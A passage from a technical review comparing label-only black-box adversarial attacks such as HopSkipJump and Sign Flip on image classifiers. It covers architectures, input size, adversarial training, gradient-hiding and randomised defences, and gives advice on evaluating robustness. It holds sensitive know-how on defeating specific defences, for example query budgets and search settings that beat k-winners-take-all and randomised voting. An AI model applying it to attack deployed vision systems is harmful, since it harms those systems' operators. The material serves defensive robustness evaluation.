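Neither of the other two papers found HopSkipJump doing much worse on Inception-v3 than on ResNet-50. Both found it doing badly on both. In Wang and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, half of the successes came within 401 queries, and the attack achieved little with the remaining 9,600. This looks more like a stalled search than a robust network. (One entry in that table may be a copying error. The mean and median query counts for HopSkipJump on Inception-v3 are identical to those for RayS on DenseNet-161.)

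Ma, Guo and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on Inception-v3 and saw no such collapse. They used 299×299 images for every ImageNet model, so input size can't explain the differences between their networks. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump's mean distortion was about twice as high on Inception-v3 as on ResNet-101, both in ℓ∞ (0.059 against 0.028) and in ℓ2 (7.97 against 4.02). Inception-v3 therefore seems harder to attack, and distortions twice as large will cause more failures when the distortion limit is tight.

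This still doesn't explain why HopSkipJump failed on every image in the targeted tests. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks by Ma, Guo and colleagues, HopSkipJump's mean distortion at 10,000 queries was only 18% higher on Inception-v3 than on ResNet-101.

Their settings may explain part of the difference. On ImageNet, they made HopSkipJump's binary search 1,000 times coarser than the default. If their code also scales the probe length with the search precision, as the original derivation does, the probes would have been 1,000 times longer and much less likely to disappear in rounding. Weilun Chen and colleagues used default settings. But rounding can't fully explain the difference, because default probes change a typical entry only about 2.4 times less at 299×299 than at 224×224, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 96.1% of images with ResNet-50. The cause is still unclear, so the 73-point lead shouldn't count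 as evidence about architecture.

The smaller search space raised Sign Flip's mean number of queries for untargeted attacks by 20% on Inception-v3 but lowered it by 12% to 17% on the other three networks.

The smaller space added about ten successes on Inception-v3, but most of the increase in mean queries must come from slower attacks on the other images. The averages cover only successful attacks, so extra successes on difficult images can raise them. But even if each of the ten had used all 20,000 queries and nothing else had changed, the mean would have risen by only about 180.

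In targeted attacks on the same network, however, the smaller space lowered the median from 38,056 to 32,210 queries, though the success rate fell from 97.0% to 95.8%. A tester should try a reduced space on the model under test rather than assume that it helps or that it always fails on one type of network.

### Input size

A 299×299 image has 78% more pixels than a 224×224 image, so an attack that searches the full image space needs 78% more probes to estimate the normal to the decision boundary as accurately.

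The added difficulty is clearest at small query budgets and in targeted attacks. The next table gives the median ℓ2 distortions from Chen and colleagues' tests of HopSkipJump, converted to the typical change per entry in brightness steps out of 255.

| Data set and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32, untargeted | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, 224×224, untargeted | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
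| CIFAR-10, 32×32, targeted | 11.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, 224×224, targeted | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

In untargeted attacks, the change per entry is much larger on ImageNet at first, but the gap closes by 20,000 queries. In targeted attacks, it is still about seven times as large on ImageNet. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and the ResNet there has 50 layers instead of 20, so input size isn't the only difference.

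HopSkipJump's lead over the boundary attack is greater on larger images. At 20,000 queries in untargeted attacks, the boundary attack's ℓ2 distortion is 3.2 times HopSkipJump's on ImageNet, compared with 2.1 times on CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks, it is 3.7 times on ImageNet and 2.8 times on CIFAR-10. Both attacks need more queries on larger images, and the boundary attack, the slower of the two, is further from converging.

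### Training can matter more than depth

Two evaluations of RayS happen to test the effect of training method. Chen and Gu (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2024) both ran the attack on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The median number of queries was similar on Inception-v3, at 370 in the first paper and 339 in the second, but rose from 296 to 721 on ResNet-50.

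The likely reason is that the two papers attacked different versions of ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues used the latest weights from torchvision, a standard library of image models. By then, torchvision had released new ResNet-50 weights trained with an improved recipe, but its Inception-v3 weights were still from the original release. Other differences in setup could also explain the gap, but this is less likely because the results on Inception-v3 were similar. Retraining a network of the same depth seems to have more than doubled the number of queries needed to attack it. RayS's medians ranged from 295 to 721 across all six networks in the 2024 test, so retraining had about as large an effect as changing the architecture.

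In the same paper, ADBA-md, which compares directions without running a full binary search on each, used fewer queries than RayS on every network. Its mean saving was smaller on deeper convolutional networks, which supports the claim about depth, but the medians show a different pattern.

| Network | Saving in mean queries | Saving in median queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 62% |
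| DenseNet-161 | 38% | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 35% | 51% |

The decline in the mean may therefore come from a few difficult images rather than the typical one. The DenseNet-161 row also relies on the RayS figures that may have been miscopied. ViT-B/32, on which ADBA-md saved least, is a transformer with only 12 main blocks, so depth doesn't explain its result.

### Transformers

The saving on transformers depends on which attacks a tester compares. In the 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, Sign-OPT's advantage over HopSkipJump was smaller on two transformers than on Inception-v4. After 10,000 untargeted queries, Sign-OPT's mean ℓ2 distortion was 25% lower than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4, 19% lower on ViT and 7% lower on the Swin Transformer.

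ARS-OPT-S, which adds momentum and a reduced search space, keeps a large advantage over HopSkipJump on a transformer. Xu and colleagues found that, at the same query budget, its distortion was 66% lower than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 and 62.5% lower on the Swin Transformer. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the reduction was 62% on Inception-v4 and 70% on the Swin Transformer. HopSkipJump searched the full image space in these tests, so part of the advantage comes from ARS-OPT-S's smaller search space, which should help on both networks.

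### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hinders these attacks more than depth or architecture does. When Chen and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries. On a network with defensive distillation, it succeeded on 86% after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.

Even 11.0% was more than the 7.4% that BIM achieved. BIM is a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. A label-only attack outperformed it, which suggests that BIM was not the strongest test of this network. Chen and colleagues note that stronger white-box attacks had reduced the network's accuracy to close to 87.58%, its accuracy under HopSkipJump.

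Weilun Chen and colleagues tested seven defences published between 2017 and 2020. The next table gives the success rates of untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. The label-only attacks could make up to 50,000 queries on the last two defences and up to 100,000 on the others.

| Defence and data set | White-box attack | HopSkipJump | Sign Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.9% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
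| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 25.2% | 29.8% |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet | 88.0% | 44.0% | 51.3% |
| Feature Scatter, CIFAR-10 | 23.2% | 42.0% | 52.3% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 74.7% |
| Thermometer Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13.1% | 92.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction, ImageNet | 100% | 8.4% | 91.2% |

Sign Flip beat HopSkipJump by 5 to 8 percentage points on models defended with standard adversarial training, TRADES or feature denoising. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, and feature denoising adds layers that filter the network's internal signals.

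The white-box results roughly indicate how much more Sign Flip could have achieved. On standard adversarial training, HopSkipJump was 16.9 points behind the white-box attack, and Sign Flip closed 7.6 of those points, or 45%. It closed 52% of the gap on TRADES but only 17% on feature denoising, where it was still 36.7 points behind. (The paper's text puts this last difference at about 31%, but its table gives 88.0% for the white-box attack and 51.3% for Sign Flip.) Weilun Chen and colleagues attribute the large gap on ImageNet to the size of its images, which makes every label-only attack harder.

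On the images that HopSkipJump could fool, Sign Flip still needed fewer queries on average: 48% fewer against standard adversarial training, 67% fewer against TRADES and 43% fewer against feature denoising. But it didn't fool many more images than HopSkipJump, because neither attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on most of the remaining images.

Those budgets are far larger than undefended networks require. The median successful Sign Flip attack took 282 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet and 5,486 on the adversarially trained network, where fewer than half as many attacks succeeded. A tester who stops at 2,000 queries because that was enough for an undefended model will overstate the robustness of a defended one.

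Distortions follow the same pattern. In Ma, Guo and colleagues' untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on the undefended WRN-28, HopSkipJump's mean distortion fell 90%, from 0.090 at 300 queries to 0.009 at 10,000. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, also for CIFAR-10, it fell only 59%, from 0.181 to 0.075.

The Tangent Attack did no better on that defended network. Its mean distortion after 10,000 queries was also 0.075, though it had no general advantage in ℓ∞ on undefended networks either. In ℓ2, where it normally helps, it beat HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models but lost to it in untargeted ones. Ma, Guo and colleagues suggest that the boundaries of these models are extremely curved in the untargeted case. If so, the Tangent Attack would lose its advantage, because it calculates its best step by assuming a flat boundary.

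### Defences that hide the gradient

Sign Flip's lead is much larger on defences that interfere with gradients, such as Thermometer Encoding and bit-depth reduction, which both turn pixel values into coarse levels. An adapted white-box attack, which substitutes an approximate gradient for the missing one, succeeded on every image against both defences. Sign Flip succeeded on nearly every image, while HopSkipJump succeeded on only 13.1% and 8.4%.

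Coarse levels probably make HopSkipJump fail for the same reason that 8-bit rounding does, while Sign Flip's changes are large enough to remain after the conversion. HopSkipJump's few successes came early, with medians of 310 and 159 queries.

HopSkipJump had a success rate of 13.1% against Thermometer Encoding and 34.0% against adversarial training, so a tester who ran only this attack would have found Thermometer Encoding more robust. White-box attacks reversed the ranking, with success rates of 100% against Thermometer Encoding and 50.9% against adversarial training. This is a serious risk for an evaluation, since people often run a label-only attack because they suspect that a defence hides its gradients.

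The next two defences look strong against PGD but not against Sign Flip. Feature Scatter is a variant of adversarial training that produces its training examples without labels. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output can jump when the input changes slightly. Against Feature Scatter, Sign Flip succeeded on 52.3% of images and PGD on 23.2%. Against k-winners-take-all, Sign Flip succeeded on 74.7% and PGD on 33.6%.

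HopSkipJump also did much better than PGD on Feature Scatter, so a tester could have found the problem with either label-only attack. On k-winners-take-all, HopSkipJump led PGD by less than 2 points, and only Sign Flip revealed the problem. Sign Flip also fooled the network with k-winners-take-all more easily than the one with standard adversarial training alone. Adding k-winners-take-all seems to have made the model weaker while making it look stronger under PGD.

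### Randomised predictions

Some defences add randomness to each prediction. Chen and colleagues tested region-based classification, which draws random points from a small box around the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The same image can get different labels on different queries.

This happens mostly near the decision boundary. Suppose the defence takes a majority vote over 101 points and there are only two labels. If each point has a 65% chance of getting the wrong label, the vote returns the original label less than once in 1,000 queries. If the chance is 55%, it does so about 16% of the time, and on the boundary, 50% of the time. A binary search therefore gets reliable answers at first and increasingly random ones as it approaches the boundary.

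HopSkipJump became unstable on this defence because it couldn't locate the boundary accurately. Chen and colleagues fixed this by stopping each binary search at a precision of 0.01. On an MNIST image, the ℓ2 search then takes 7 queries instead of 15 and skips the final halvings, where the labels are least reliable. A tester who does this must also lengthen the probes, since the search may now stop further from the boundary.

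With that change, HopSkipJump still converged slightly more slowly than on an ordinary model, but the defence gave little protection. After 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of images within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and on 93% within an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence.

Wrong labels that occur at a constant rate everywhere, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, can also send the first steps of a search the wrong way. Ma, Guo and colleagues suggest two further defences: adding random noise to every input and returning random labels near the boundary. Either should make normals harder to estimate, but random labels would also affect legitimate images near the boundary.

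Randomness also makes success harder to define. A randomised model misclassifies an adversarial example exactly on its boundary only about half the time, so a single wrong label is weak evidence that the attack worked. A tester should query each final image many times and report how often it gets the wrong label. Clean images need the same repeated queries, because a randomised model sometimes misclassifies them without any attack.

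### More recent robust models

The defences above are all at least six years old, and the attacks may rank differently on current robust models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on newer defended ImageNet models and found that even advanced attacks had limited success against simple adversarial training.

Their test of Sign Flip allowed only 1,000 queries and such a small change to the image that the attack usually failed even without a defence. A low success rate on a defended model at the same settings could therefore be due to these limits as much as to the defence. Testing a defended model may require many more queries. In Weilun Chen and colleagues' tests on feature denoising, half of Sign Flip's successes took more than 7,848 queries, and after 100,000 it still did much worse than the white-box attack.
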